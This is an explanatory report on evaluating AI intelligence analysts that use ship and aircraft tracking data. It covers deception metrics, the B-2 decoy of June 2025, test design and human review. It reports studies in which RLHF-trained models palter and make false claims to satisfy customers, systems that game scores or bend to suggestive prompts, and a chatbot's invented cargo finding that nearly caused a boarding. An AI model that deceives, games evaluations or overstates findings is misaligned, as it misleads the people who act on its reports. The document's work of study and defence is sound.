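The index can also miss paltering. If an AI analyst asserted only flight counts it rated as true and denied only those it rated as false, it would score close to 0, however selectively it chose them. The paltering label is more relevant for reports that mislead with true data.

#### After training on human feedback

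Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Liang and colleagues compared two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after a version of this training that rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction. The models played a shop assistant who knew product details that the customer couldn't see.

When the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, Llama-3-8b claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the model had no information about the feature, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The reported increase in paltering was 57.8% in the shop, but only 7.9% on a broader set of sales and advice scenarios and 4.1% on political questions.

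Paltering also did more damage after training. The researchers estimated how much each fault reduced the value customers got from their purchases, holding the other three constant. The loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, making it the most harmful of the four, while satisfaction ratings went up.

The result for missing information applies most closely to an AI analyst's work, since tracking data contain nothing about a ship's cargo or an aircraft's orders. A system trained to satisfy clients might supply the answer they hoped for. But the models tested were small and old, and their training rewarded only immediate satisfaction, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

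#### With step-by-step reasoning

Asking models to reason step by step before answering increased paltering, by 11.5% for GPT-4o-mini. It did not significantly change the Bullshit Index, but GPT-4o-mini already scored 0.952 without it, so the index had little room to rise. All six correlations in the paper's table of these scores are ten times too large for the index beside them, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. For example, the table lists a correlation of −0.48 beside 0.952, but that correlation would make the index 0.52.

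Paltering also rose by 9.7% when GPT-4o-mini was instructed to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests. A company that sells threat alerts could create the same conflict for an AI analyst.

#### Criticism and missing tests

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, re-examined a related paper that had concluded that this training can teach models to mislead people. They found major bugs in its code, corrected them for one experiment, and found no support for the original claim. This does not refute Liang and colleagues, whose experiments were different, but it is a reason for caution because it shows that such results can depend heavily on the details of the training.

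In *Output first*, Wyatt questions applying Frankfurt's idea to language models and proposes judging the quality of what they write instead. This approach suits a reviewer who has the report and the record but can't examine the model.

Few tests measure misleading by omission. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks for deception by language models and found that all test for false content, while 18% also test for omission. Only three touch on statements that are true but misleading, and none makes them its main focus. Testing for omission is difficult partly because someone must first decide what the model should have included. Tracking data make this easier, because the reviewer can have the complete list of flights and notices that the system received.

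### The bombers that flew west

In June 2025 the United States was considering whether to join Israel's attacks on Iran. Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow lies deep underground, and observers expected any American strike on it to use B-2 stealth bombers, which can carry 30,000-pound bombs.

Early on 21 June, trackers saw tanker aircraft flying in two groups of four to refuel bombers from the B-2 base in Missouri. Air traffic control audio included the call signs Mytee 11 and Mytee 21. The aircraft continued west across the Pacific, according to *B-2 Bombers Head West Across Pacific Amidst Iran Crisis* (2025), an article on the defence news site TWZ. One tracker counted at least six bombers and thought they were probably going to Guam. Unnamed American officials then told several news organisations that Guam was the destination. A Wall Street Journal reporter added that officials said nobody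 had ordered a strike on Iran.

Reuters' *US bombing of Iran started with a fake-out* (2025) reports that experts thought the bombers might be moving into position for a later strike. The Japan Times describes another interpretation, that the flights were meant to push Iran into negotiating. TWZ was more careful, stressing that there was no clear sign whether the bombers were on their way to attack.

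At about 6:40 that evening, Washington time, other B-2s began bombing Iran. The next day General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained that part of the force had flown west "as a decoy" while seven bombers flew east with little radio contact. According to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025), Caine said the seven bombers took off around midnight. They had been in the air for about 13 hours when TWZ relayed the officials' statement that there was no order to strike. Caine said very few people knew about the deception, so those officials may have been misled themselves.

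| Claim on 21 June | What emerged later |
|---|---|
| B-2s and tankers were flying west | True |
| At least six B-2s were flying west | Possibly only two |
| They were going to Guam | They were decoys, and one made an emergency landing in Honolulu |
| They were getting into position for a possible strike | Seven other B-2s carried out the strike that day |

The lower number comes from TWZ's *B-2 Used As Decoy For Iran Strike Mission Is Stuck In Hawaii* (2025), which says tankers behaved as if they were supporting a larger group of bombers. It also calls the flight a ruse designed to exploit online trackers. This is TWZ's interpretation, but Hunterbrook, a news organisation that covered the flights as they happened, cites a Pentagon statement that the westbound bombers were deliberately conspicuous.

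The westward flight was a palter by Schauer and Zeckhauser's definition, though made with aircraft instead of words. Trackers who reported the flight's direction were accurate, but anyone who stated as fact that these bombers were preparing for a later strike overreached. An analyst who relied on these flights to write "an attack on Iran is close" would have been right, but for the wrong reason.

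Some evidence pointed against the obvious interpretation. A resident of Warsaw, Missouri, had posted that nine B-2s had just flown over, "headed due east". Hunterbrook published this sighting along with the westward tracks and did not resolve the conflict between them. The Independent's *How Trump unleashed devastating 'Midnight Hammer' stealth strike on Iran* later identified two of the nine as the decoys, which fits Caine's count of seven but doesn't explain why all nine appeared to be going east.

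An AI analyst that received only flight tracks and radio calls would have missed the sighting. It could still have warned that bombers flying without a signal don't appear on a tracking map, so an empty map of the Atlantic couldn't rule them out.

Visible movements are often what they seem. ClearanceJobs' *The First Casualty Isn't Just Truth, It's Trust* (2026) describes how, in early 2026, trackers watched American fighters move to the Middle East for weeks before another round of strikes on Iran. Decoys work because observers have good reason to take most movements at face value.

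### Comparing what readers believe

A reviewer can test whether a report misleads people without knowing why the system wrote it that way. The reviewer randomly divides readers into two groups, gives one group the report and the other the full record, and asks both the same questions. For the air base, the full record would be all 12 weekly counts, the exercise announcement and the runway notice. Each reader would estimate the probability that traffic in week 12 was unusually high and the probability of an attack within a month.

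Suppose readers of the sentence "Flights have more than doubled in five weeks" put the probability of unusually high traffic at 75% on average, while readers of the full record put it at 20%. The 55-percentage-point gap measures how far the report moved readers from the belief the full record supports. It doesn't show whether the cause was paltering, overreach or clumsy writing.

The questions should ask what readers believe, not whether they trust the report. In the face-to-face land sale, sellers who had heard the palter held sharply different beliefs about the buyer's plans from those who had heard the truth, but the two groups trusted the buyer about equally until the researchers revealed the plans.

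Smaller gaps take more readers to detect. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 25 readers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 20 points. The same chance of detecting a 10-point gap would require about 100 readers per group.

To help find the cause, the reviewer can give a third group of readers the report with one true sentence added, such as "Runway repairs reduced traffic in weeks 7 to 9." If their average estimate falls from 75% to 30%, the missing sentence explains most of the gap, and the report should have included it. If the estimate barely changes, the reviewer can try another omitted fact.

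A gap can also arise because readers of the full record misunderstand it, for example by taking the code for a missing draught to mean an empty ship. A report that corrected this mistake would produce a gap by being more accurate. Experts should therefore check the record group's answers wherever the record settles the question. They should also check how the reviewer presents the record, because a chart that begins in week 7 would mislead that group too.

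The test also can't detect deception already in the record. On the afternoon of 21 June 2025, someone who read an accurate summary of the westward flights would probably have reached the same wrong conclusion about the B-2s as someone who read all the public tracking data. The test would have shown almost no gap between their conclusions unless the full record included the post from Missouri.

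## Designing a test that scores data and inference separately

On the afternoon of 21 June 2025, public flight data couldn't show whether American bombers were about to attack Iran, so the right answer for any analyst, human or AI, was that the question was still open. A test can reward that answer only if it includes unsettled cases, where the data is insufficient to answer the question and a firm answer is an error. It also has to score how accurately the analyst reads the data separately from how soundly they reason from it.

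None of the tests on ship and aircraft tracks described earlier scored both the data and the inference. The methods below come from tests of AI on other material, including medical records, election results, mathematics problems and forecasting questions. The research on grading intelligence reports is about people rating reports that other people wrote.

### Building the test

The designers start by saving a fixed copy of everything the system will see, since data providers can change old records. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer show the original figures, so a test built on those databases would give a system information that nobody had in 2001. The designers then check the copy by comparing positions with a second sensor where they can and looking for impossible speeds, like the one in the Voyager I's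 track. An error they miss could later look like the system's mistake.

They then write observation questions, which have exact answers, and inference questions, which may not. For the Halden Rose, the list might begin like this:

| Question | Type | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| What draught did the ship report after the gap? | Observation | 11 metres |
| How many messages did it send between 05:00 and 22:00, according to the log? | Observation | None |
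| How many bright patches does the radar image show? | Observation | Two |
| Did the ship load from another vessel? | Inference | The record does not settle this |
| Was it filling a secret stockpile? | Inference | The record does not settle this |

A short program can compute the answers to most of the observation questions from the saved copy. Some of these questions should involve codes for missing values, such as a draught of 0, to catch systems that take them literally.

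Every inference question should offer several explanations plus "the record does not settle this". If only the unsettled cases offered that option, its presence would give the answer away. The system also gives each explanation a probability, and the designers decide beforehand what counts as a firm answer, such as 90% or more for one explanation. A system can therefore give an explanation a 20% chance in an unsettled case without losing points. Where the designers know the true cause, they can also calculate a Brier score.

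Marking a case as settled or unsettled requires a definition of each. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests systems that work with images as well as text, calls a case answerable if the evidence is sufficient and unambiguous, and unanswerable if the necessary information is missing, ambiguous, contradictory or out of scope. Unanswerable cases include those where several answers are equally defensible, such as when low transmitter power and a switched-off transmitter would explain a silence equally well.

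A useful test needs plenty of answerable and unanswerable questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) evaluated a model on 8,220 questions from the benchmark AbstentionBench, of which 3,678 (44.7%) had no answer. Some of the benchmark's questions rest on a false premise, and a test using tracking data can include similar ones. For example, "Why did the crew switch off the transmitter?" has no right answer if the crew left it on and the receivers lost the signal.

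The test should report three separate numbers: the share of observation questions answered correctly, the share of settled cases answered correctly, and the share of unsettled cases that got a firm answer.

### Four controls

A system can still give the right answer for the wrong reason. Test designers can catch some of these cases by changing the record or the prompt and checking how that affects the answer.

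#### Similar records with different causes

The Eagle S and the Fitburg, the two ships that dragged anchors over Baltic cables, would make a good pair of test cases. Given only the ships' tracks, a system should decline to say whether either crew acted on purpose. A firm answer would mean it was guessing or drawing on news coverage. Once it also receives the courts' findings about the anchor locks, it should treat the two cases differently.

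Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, built two versions of a set of artificial medical records. In the first, an exposure caused cancer, but adjusting for patients' later clinic visits and medication would lead an analyst to underestimate the harm. In the second, the exposure was harmless, but the same adjustment made it look dangerous. Sound analysis gives the right answer for both versions, while an agent that always reports harm is right only about the first.

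Paired cases can contain clues that reveal the answer without the intended reasoning. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer over 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions generated from news reports. The set's creators had added similar questions with opposite outcomes, but many questions were still oddly specific, such as whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. In a test on ships, the guilty vessels might all be tankers and the innocent ones ferries. The designers can check for this by giving a simple program only the ship's type and the date, and they need better pairs if it beats chance.

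#### Removing the decisive item

If an answer depends on one piece of evidence, the system's confidence should fall when that piece is removed. *AbstentionBench* (2025) made some of its unanswerable questions by copying solvable problems and deleting all the text before the final question.

Deleting a single item is a harder test. In the invented Karsholm case, vehicle carriers went to Karsholm while dredging closed their usual terminal. A system that is 90% sure the closure explains the move when the files include the dredging notice should be much less sure when the notice is deleted. If it stays at 90%, it probably wasn't relying on the notice. The designers should also delete something irrelevant, such as the weather at another port, and check that the answer stays the same. If the system's confidence falls after both deletions, it may just be reacting to shorter files.

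A system that gives a firm answer after a deletion may still have noticed the gap. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have some internal understanding of whether a problem can be solved, but fail to decline when it can't be. Designers can check for this by asking the system in a separate run whether the record settles the question. If it answers no but still gives a firm answer in the main test, its developers should work on how it reports what it has recognised.

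#### False records

Some cases should contain a planted falsehood to test whether the system checks its data before interpreting them. An easy one is a ship that jumps 300 miles in an hour. A harder one is a smooth, plausible track that only a satellite image contradicts, like the false warship tracks that Global Fishing Watch investigated. The designers should count both the false records the system flags and the genuine ones it flags by mistake, since otherwise a system that flags everything would get full marks. They should keep these cases out of the other scores.

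The closest published example is a study of people, described in a review by Palmieri and colleagues. Researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write fake reports about cyber threats. Ten professional threat hunters accepted most of the fakes as true, about as often as they accepted real reports. The sample was small, but false material is common enough to make the test worthwhile. Another study in the review found misinformation in 9% of 1.96 million tweets from open-source intelligence communities.

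#### Neutral and suggestive prompts

Here the tester changes the request but keeps the same record. The tester might ask neutrally what explains the Halden Rose's silence, or might use a suggestive prompt, saying that the client suspects a secret stockpile and wants supporting evidence.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI systems run nearly 5,000 analyses to test fixed hypotheses on three datasets. One hypothesis was that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The most sceptical prompt called the hypothesis implausible, while the most suggestive one encouraged the system to keep trying analyses until one supported it. The share of runs that found the hypothesis supported differed between these two prompts by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made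 only a modest difference by comparison. A test should therefore include both a mild hint and an explicit request for support, because a system that isn't swayed by the hint may still follow the request.

Changing only the names in a dataset can change an AI agent's conclusion. Yang gave four agents identical data under different labels and never suggested a conclusion. In one task, the agents used 843 artificial records of past conflicts, expert opinions and simulations to judge whether an attacker's chance of decisive success was above 50%. The labels were China attacking Taiwan, Turkey attacking Cyprus, or an unnamed state attacking an unnamed island. The true figure was always 58%. In this task and two others, on medicine and elections, agents said yes most often when the label matched what they already believed likely and least often when it contradicted their beliefs.

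A designer could run each ship case under several flags and with none to see whether the flag changes the answer. Yang points out that using prior knowledge isn't always a mistake, and a ship's flag can be real evidence about its trade. In an unsettled case, the flag may reasonably move the probabilities a little, but it shouldn't turn "the record does not settle this" into a firm answer. A client who asks what a track shows may not know that the flag changed the answer. In Yang's medical task, tighter instructions about what to estimate and which variables came after the exposure reduced the effect of prior knowledge but did not remove it.

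### What one score hides

Suppose two systems take a test with 50 settled and 50 unsettled cases:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Fields read correctly | 98% | 90% |
| Settled cases answered correctly | 48 of 50 (96%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Unsettled cases given a firm answer | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| All cases handled correctly | 58 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The last row counts right answers in settled cases and refusals to commit in unsettled ones, and B wins on that measure. In a test with only settled cases, like the 27 questions that Merten and colleagues wrote, A would win 96% to 60%. At these rates, A comes out ahead whenever settled cases make up more than 62.5% of the test, so a designer could determine the winner by changing the proportion of settled cases.

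The combined score also gives developers little idea of what to fix. A reads the data well but draws conclusions the data don't support. B's trouble with settled cases may come from misreading. If a case depends on five fields and B reads each one correctly 90% of the time, it gets all five right in only 59% of cases, close to its actual score of 60%. To check this, the designers can give B the correct values and ask the inference questions again. They should also record whether B answered wrongly or refused to answer in the 20 settled cases it missed, because a refusal is usually less dangerous.

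With only 50 unsettled cases, chance affects the results. The usual 95% margin for a proportion p in n cases is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 50 unsettled cases, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points for both A's 80% and B's 20%. A's true rate of firm answers could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%, and B's from 9% to 31%. These ranges are far enough apart to show that A clearly overreaches more. But two systems at 20% and 28% would be too close to rank, and reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 246 unsettled cases. Running the same 50 cases five times wouldn't be enough, because the repeated answers aren't independent.

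Unwarranted firm answers matter more in real work if most questions are unsettled. Suppose analysts give systems A and B the same 1,000 gaps in ship tracks, and the record is sufficient to establish the cause of only 100. A would explain 96 correctly and give 720 unwarranted firm answers, while B would explain 60 correctly and give 180 unwarranted ones. Even with B, a client who acted on every firm answer would have adequate evidence at most a quarter of the time.

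### Difficulties in running the test

Reviewers have to decide which cases are unsettled, and hindsight makes that harder. A reviewer who knows that a Finnish court convicted the Fitburg's captain may see intent in the ship's track. Reviewers should therefore see only the saved record, work independently, and mark a case as settled only if they can point to the evidence that decides it. It would be better to keep the cases they disagree about and report them separately, because dropping them all would leave only easy cases in the test.

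Disagreement among competent analysts can be a sign that a case is unsettled. Bertran and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 29 research teams analysed the red card data; 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In the AI version, even runs that passed a check of their methods reached opposite conclusions from the same data. Agreement is less informative, because systems with similar beliefs can all make the same unsupported inference.

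Another problem is that the outcome of a real case may be in the model's training data. In pilot runs for the red card task, some systems repeated the published findings without analysing the data. Changing a ship's name and dates helps, but a model may still recognise a famous track such as the Ever Given's. Using events from after the model's stated training cutoff isn't completely safe either. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and reported no record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They note that this could have been a guess, since the visit was already under discussion. The model's release date is a safer limit, provided the system can't search the web and its developer hasn't added news to its instructions.

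Designers can avoid the problem by inventing cases, as Yang did, but invented cases are less realistic. A mixture of invented cases and recent real ones seems sensible. Designers should also keep some answers unpublished, because a published test can end up in the training data of later models.

Automated graders introduce their own errors. Bertran and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check every run, and it was also one of the four models doing the analyses. It rejected 18% of its own runs and 26% to 48% of each other model's. Sonnet's analyses could have been better, or it could have graded them more leniently. Fixed answer options largely remove the need for a grader. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* similarly trains its model to decline with an exact phrase, which a program can detect.

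Real reports are free text, however, and a system that ticks the right box may still draw unwarranted conclusions in its prose. Designers should have it write a short report on some of the same cases, then grade it using human raters or a tool such as SmoothScore. Graders will need strict rules for what counts as declining to draw a conclusion. AbstentionBench accepts caveats as a form of declining, so a grader would have to decide whether "The tanker supplied a secret stockpile, though more data would be helpful" counts.

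A system can also exploit the scoring. If 20 questions all depend on whether one crisis led to war, a system that answers them all as if war were certain will score either very well or very badly. Paleka and colleagues warn that such a system is more likely to top a ranking than a well-calibrated forecaster is. Using only one case from each crisis removes most of this advantage.

A system could also do the opposite and answer "the record does not settle this" every time. It would handle 50 of the 100 cases correctly, only eight fewer than System A. The separate scores would show the problem, because the system would get none of the 50 settled cases right.

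### Separating information from judgment

US intelligence agencies also regard excessive caution as a fault. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) is the text of ICD 203, the directive that sets the probability ranges for words such as "likely". ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. The directive tells analysts not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". That is part of one of its nine standards for analytic work, which could apply to a report on the Halden Rose as follows:

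| Standard | In a report on the Halden Rose |
|---|---|
| Describe sources and their quality | A person typed the draught entry |
| Explain uncertainty | Give a probability for a transfer at sea, and the reasons for it |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgments | Keep the 19-hour gap apart from its possible cause |
| Analyse alternatives | Consider low power and poor reception |
| Show relevance to the reader | Explain what a stockpile would mean for the client |
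| Argue clearly and logically | Put the main conclusion first and include contrary evidence |
| Explain changes from earlier reports | Say if last week's report called the ship idle |
| Make accurate judgments | State clearly what is likely, even when that is difficult |
| Use visual information where it helps | Show the gap on a map without drawing a line across it |

Under the third standard, which is the most relevant to overreach, analysts should distinguish the underlying information from assumptions and judgments. Assumptions frame or support an argument, and judgments are conclusions drawn from the information and assumptions. If an argument depends on an assumption, analysts should state the assumption and explain what would change if it were wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name future evidence that would alter their judgment.

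For the Halden Rose, an analyst might write: "The log holds no messages from the ship for 19 hours. We assume receivers covered the area. The crew probably switched the transmitter off. We would withdraw that judgment if coverage was poor. A message picked up by a passing ship during the gap would also change it." The first sentence is information, the second is an assumption and the third is a judgment. "The ship went dark for 19 hours" mixes all three together, because many readers will take "went dark" to mean that the crew deliberately switched the transmitter off.

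ICD 203 also distinguishes an event's likelihood from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgment, and forbids putting both in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks this rule. But according to the National Intelligence University, the directive didn't define the confidence levels, and analysts and agencies have used them inconsistently. An AI analyst trained on their reports could learn the same inconsistency.

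### How consistently people apply the standards

ODNI has a detailed rating scale for judging whether reports meet these standards. Raters score most standards from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). Researchers have tested versions of the scale on reports about invented problems. The raters in those tests had marked student essays or were familiar with marking schemes, but they were not intelligence officers.

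In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues had 15 people rate the same 64 reports after two hours of training. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement. Values below 0.40 count as poor and values above 0.75 as excellent.

| Raters whose scores are averaged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

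One rater's score is not a sound basis for choosing between two AI analysts, and the researchers recommend at least three raters. Raters found the standard on visual information hard to apply. Dropping it raised the agreement among three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, nearly as much as adding three more raters.

Training may help raters agree. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, found agreement of only 0.29 among three raters who had simply read the scale. In a second experiment, new raters first discussed a sample report in small groups, and agreement was 0.61. But that figure comes from ten reports and is very uncertain. The researchers had also chosen reports that caused the most disagreement in the first experiment, so agreement would probably have risen somewhat without any training. Agreement also depended on how they combined the scores. When they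 gave some standards more weight than others, it was zero without the group exercise and 0.49 with it.

Raters can agree and still reward the wrong things. In *Better Together*, participants complained of "box-ticking", and one said the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". A language model can easily produce those headings and still mislabel an inference, as in "Observation: the ship went dark to avoid detection", where the motive is inferred. When designers score how well a report separates information from judgment, they should check that each statement under "observations" is in the record.

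The scale also handles accuracy poorly. Its levels for that standard are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", and *Better Together* gave them 0, 1 and 2 points, so a writer could gain a point by deleting an "if" that the evidence required. Neither study tested whether reports with high ratings reached more accurate conclusions. A test with known answers could check this by comparing the ratings with how often analysts gave firm answers in cases the evidence didn't settle.

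van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, raises the same objection to total scores as the example of Systems A and B. van Gelder, who worked on the research project behind both studies, points out that adding up the ratings makes every standard optional, so a report with terrible logic can still get a high total. Multiplying them would fix that, but a report might then score zero for lacking a chart. A better solution is to set minimums for the qualities that matter most. If a buyer required 95% of fields read correctly and firm answers in no more than 10% of unsettled cases, Systems A and B would both fail.

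### What current evaluations lack

Palmieri and colleagues' 2026 review shows that AI for open-source intelligence is far from being tested this way. Without a shared benchmark, research groups typically invent their own measures, which later groups don't adopt, and test on private data. None of the studies saved copies of their online sources, so nobody can repeat a test once the pages change or disappear. No study systematically checked whether small changes in a prompt altered the answers to intelligence questions. The studies tested agent systems only under ordinary conditions, with no deliberately false material.

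The only measured rate of fabrication, 4%, comes from a private, curated collection that other researchers can't use. The system tested also failed to complete 11% of its tasks.

Two studies in the review show that a test of knowledge alone can miss weaknesses in analysis. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, GPT-4o scored 91%, while human experts averaged 72%. The other study based its tasks on the work of real threat analysts and had models sort 488 articles, research 55 web pages and draft reports. The models sorted adequately, but none produced acceptable reports on complex questions about who was behind an attack. These models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

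The review also found that human evaluations were too small. Two had only ten participants, while the reviewers consider 30 the conventional minimum. Nearly everyone in the field agrees that human analysts should check what AI systems write, but none of the studies of agent systems tested whether those analysts catch the errors. They may not, since the threat hunters accepted most of the fake reports.

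## Reviewing an AI-assisted report before anyone acts on it

In spring 2026, American officials caught a serious error in an AI-assisted intelligence report about a Chinese ship's cargo, but only after military aircraft were in the air. This is the best-documented case of its kind, though the error came from cargo information and not from the ship's track. The other evidence on human review comes from experiments with chatbot users and from an air strike on a school, so nobody has yet tested the review procedure below on tracking data.

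### The near-boarding of a Chinese ship

CNN first reported the story on 18 September, relying on four unnamed sources. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) places the events in the middle of the war with Iran.

An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) notes that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

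Next, the analyst had AI rewrite this answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the finished document circulated within the military. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that commanders treated it as accurate and began preparing to board the ship. According to CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of the four sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of those two and one other source said that military planes were in the air.

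Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The military then called off the boarding. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions. Central Command, which runs US military operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer questions about the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Within days, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish the failures. The public account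 therefore still depends on CNN's four sources.

### What kind of error it was

CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying, which makes the chatbot's mistake hard to classify. Three invented manifests show the possibilities:

| If the manifest listed | The chatbot's fault was |
|---|---|
| Vacuum pumps, which food factories and uranium enrichment plants both use | Overreach: it stated a possible use as fact |
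| A product code that it took for a different product | Misreading genuine data |
| Nothing with any nuclear use | Invention |

The Maritime Executive describes the conclusion as made up, and the senators wrote of a potential "AI-hallucination". Both descriptions suggest invention, but CNN's statement that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material" would fit any of the three.

The case only partly resembles overreach from tracking data. An AI analyst working only from tracks also can't see what is in a hold, and could make an equally firm claim about the cargo. But this chatbot had cargo information and classified material, and may have invented its answer. The case also doesn't show how often such errors occur, because CNN's sources said that comparable ones had happened before but didn't say how many.

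### Where someone could have caught it

The claim passed through several hands before anyone compared it with the evidence.

| Stage | What happened | A check that might have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answered | It identified the cargo as weapons components | Ask for the exact manifest entry and read it |
| The analyst accepted the answer | The analyst did not notice the error | Show the entry to someone who knows the goods |
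| AI formatted the report | The claim appeared in a standard layout | Label the AI's sentences and attach its original answer |
| The report circulated | Commanders treated it as accurate | Hold back any major claim with no record attached |
| Forces prepared to board | Aircraft took off | Require a second, independent source for the cargo |
| Officials looked closer | They found the error | This check worked |

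The officials found the mistake by checking the underlying intelligence. The analyst could probably have found it the same way before anyone else read the claim.

According to Schuler, the familiar layout apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers may assume from such a layout that a trained person has weighed each sentence, but it is no longer evidence of that once AI can produce it in seconds.

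Feng quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who advises keeping to the traditional practice of checking information against multiple sources. That is sensible, but the chatbot had already drawn on both public and classified material, and using both helps only if each separately supports the claim about the cargo.

### A short review procedure

Someone other than the analyst who wrote the report should take these steps:

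1. Trace each important claim to a record. Open the message, image or manifest entry, check its date, and see whether it supports the sentence. If there is no record, remove the claim or turn it into an open question.
2. Mark what AI wrote. Keep the analyst's question and the model's original answer, and include sentences that AI only reworded, since rewording can turn "may have loaded" into "loaded".
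3. Separate observations from inferences, as ICD 203 already requires of American intelligence analysts.
4. Ask for the best rival explanation, preferably from a colleague who has seen the record but not the conclusion.
5. Match the checking to the cost of acting on the report if it is wrong.

Suppose a navy is thinking of boarding the Halden Rose. After the first three steps, the report might look like this:

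| Sentence | Written by | Record | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log holds no messages from the ship for 19 hours | AI | Database query and the rows it returned | Observation |
| The draught entry rose from 7 metres to 11 | AI | Two AIS messages | Observation |
| The tanker loaded fuel at sea | AI | The draught entries and two patches on a radar image | Inference |
| It was filling a secret stockpile | AI | None | Inference |
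| The navy should board it | Human analyst | None of its own; depends on the stockpile claim | Recommendation |

The only sentence a person wrote depends on the one claim that no record supports. At the fourth step, a colleague could suggest a routine fuel transfer with the transmitter on low power, which would explain every observation in the table and leave the navy with no good reason to board.

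#### How sure is sure enough

The fifth step can be put as a formula. Let B be the benefit of boarding a ship that really is supplying a stockpile, and C the harm of boarding an innocent one, both compared with leaving the ship alone. If p is the probability that the claim is true, boarding is worthwhile on average only when:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If wrongly boarding a tanker would do nine times as much harm as rightly boarding one would do good, the navy needs to be more than 90% sure that the tanker is supplying a stockpile before boarding it. Ordering another satellite image needs only a little more than a 2% chance, if a useful image is worth 49 times what a wasted one costs. A one-in-five chance therefore justifies ordering the image but not boarding the tanker.

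The same numbers show how good a review has to be. Take 100 reports that each recommend a boarding, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. Suppose that any review also rejects 4 of the right reports by mistake, and count each correct boarding as +1 and each wrong one as −9:

| Review | Correct boardings | Wrong boardings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | −100 |
| Catches half the wrong reports | 76 | 10 | −14 |
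| Catches 90% of them | 76 | 2 | +58 |

A review that catches half the errors prevents ten wrong boardings, but the navy would still do better by never boarding at all. The assumed weight of nine is probably far too low if a mistake could start a war between nuclear powers.

A cargo ship travelling at 12 knots is slow enough for a warship to follow while reviewers check the report. Crews can also prepare during the review, provided it ends before the first irreversible step. A warning of incoming missiles leaves much less time, so most checks on a missile-warning system have to happen in advance.

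### Whether human reviewers notice

President Trump told Time magazine in April 2026 that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America. That safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because in CNN's account people made the decisions about the Chinese ship and still put planes in the air in response to a false report.

Defense One (2026) describes research published in January by the Wharton business school, which found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper from February found that flattery from chatbots gives users false confidence and keeps them within their existing biases.

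Both studies looked at people who were using a chatbot themselves, so the findings apply more directly to the analyst who asked about the manifest than to an officer reading the finished report. The ten threat hunters who accepted most of GPT-2's fake reports were closer to that officer's position.

There is much less evidence on what helps reviewers catch more errors, but a few findings suggest that seeing the underlying records helps. The officials who stopped the boarding had gone back to the underlying intelligence. The AI agents in OverclaimBench rarely reported a planted defect unless they had received the evidence of it. Human reviewers may differ from AI agents, but those who receive only a polished report also lack the evidence. Giving reviewers the records along with the report is probably the most valuable change, and it takes little effort.

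The Princeton result is a reason not to rely on a chatbot to check its own answer. If the analyst already believes the nuclear components exist, the reply may just strengthen that belief.

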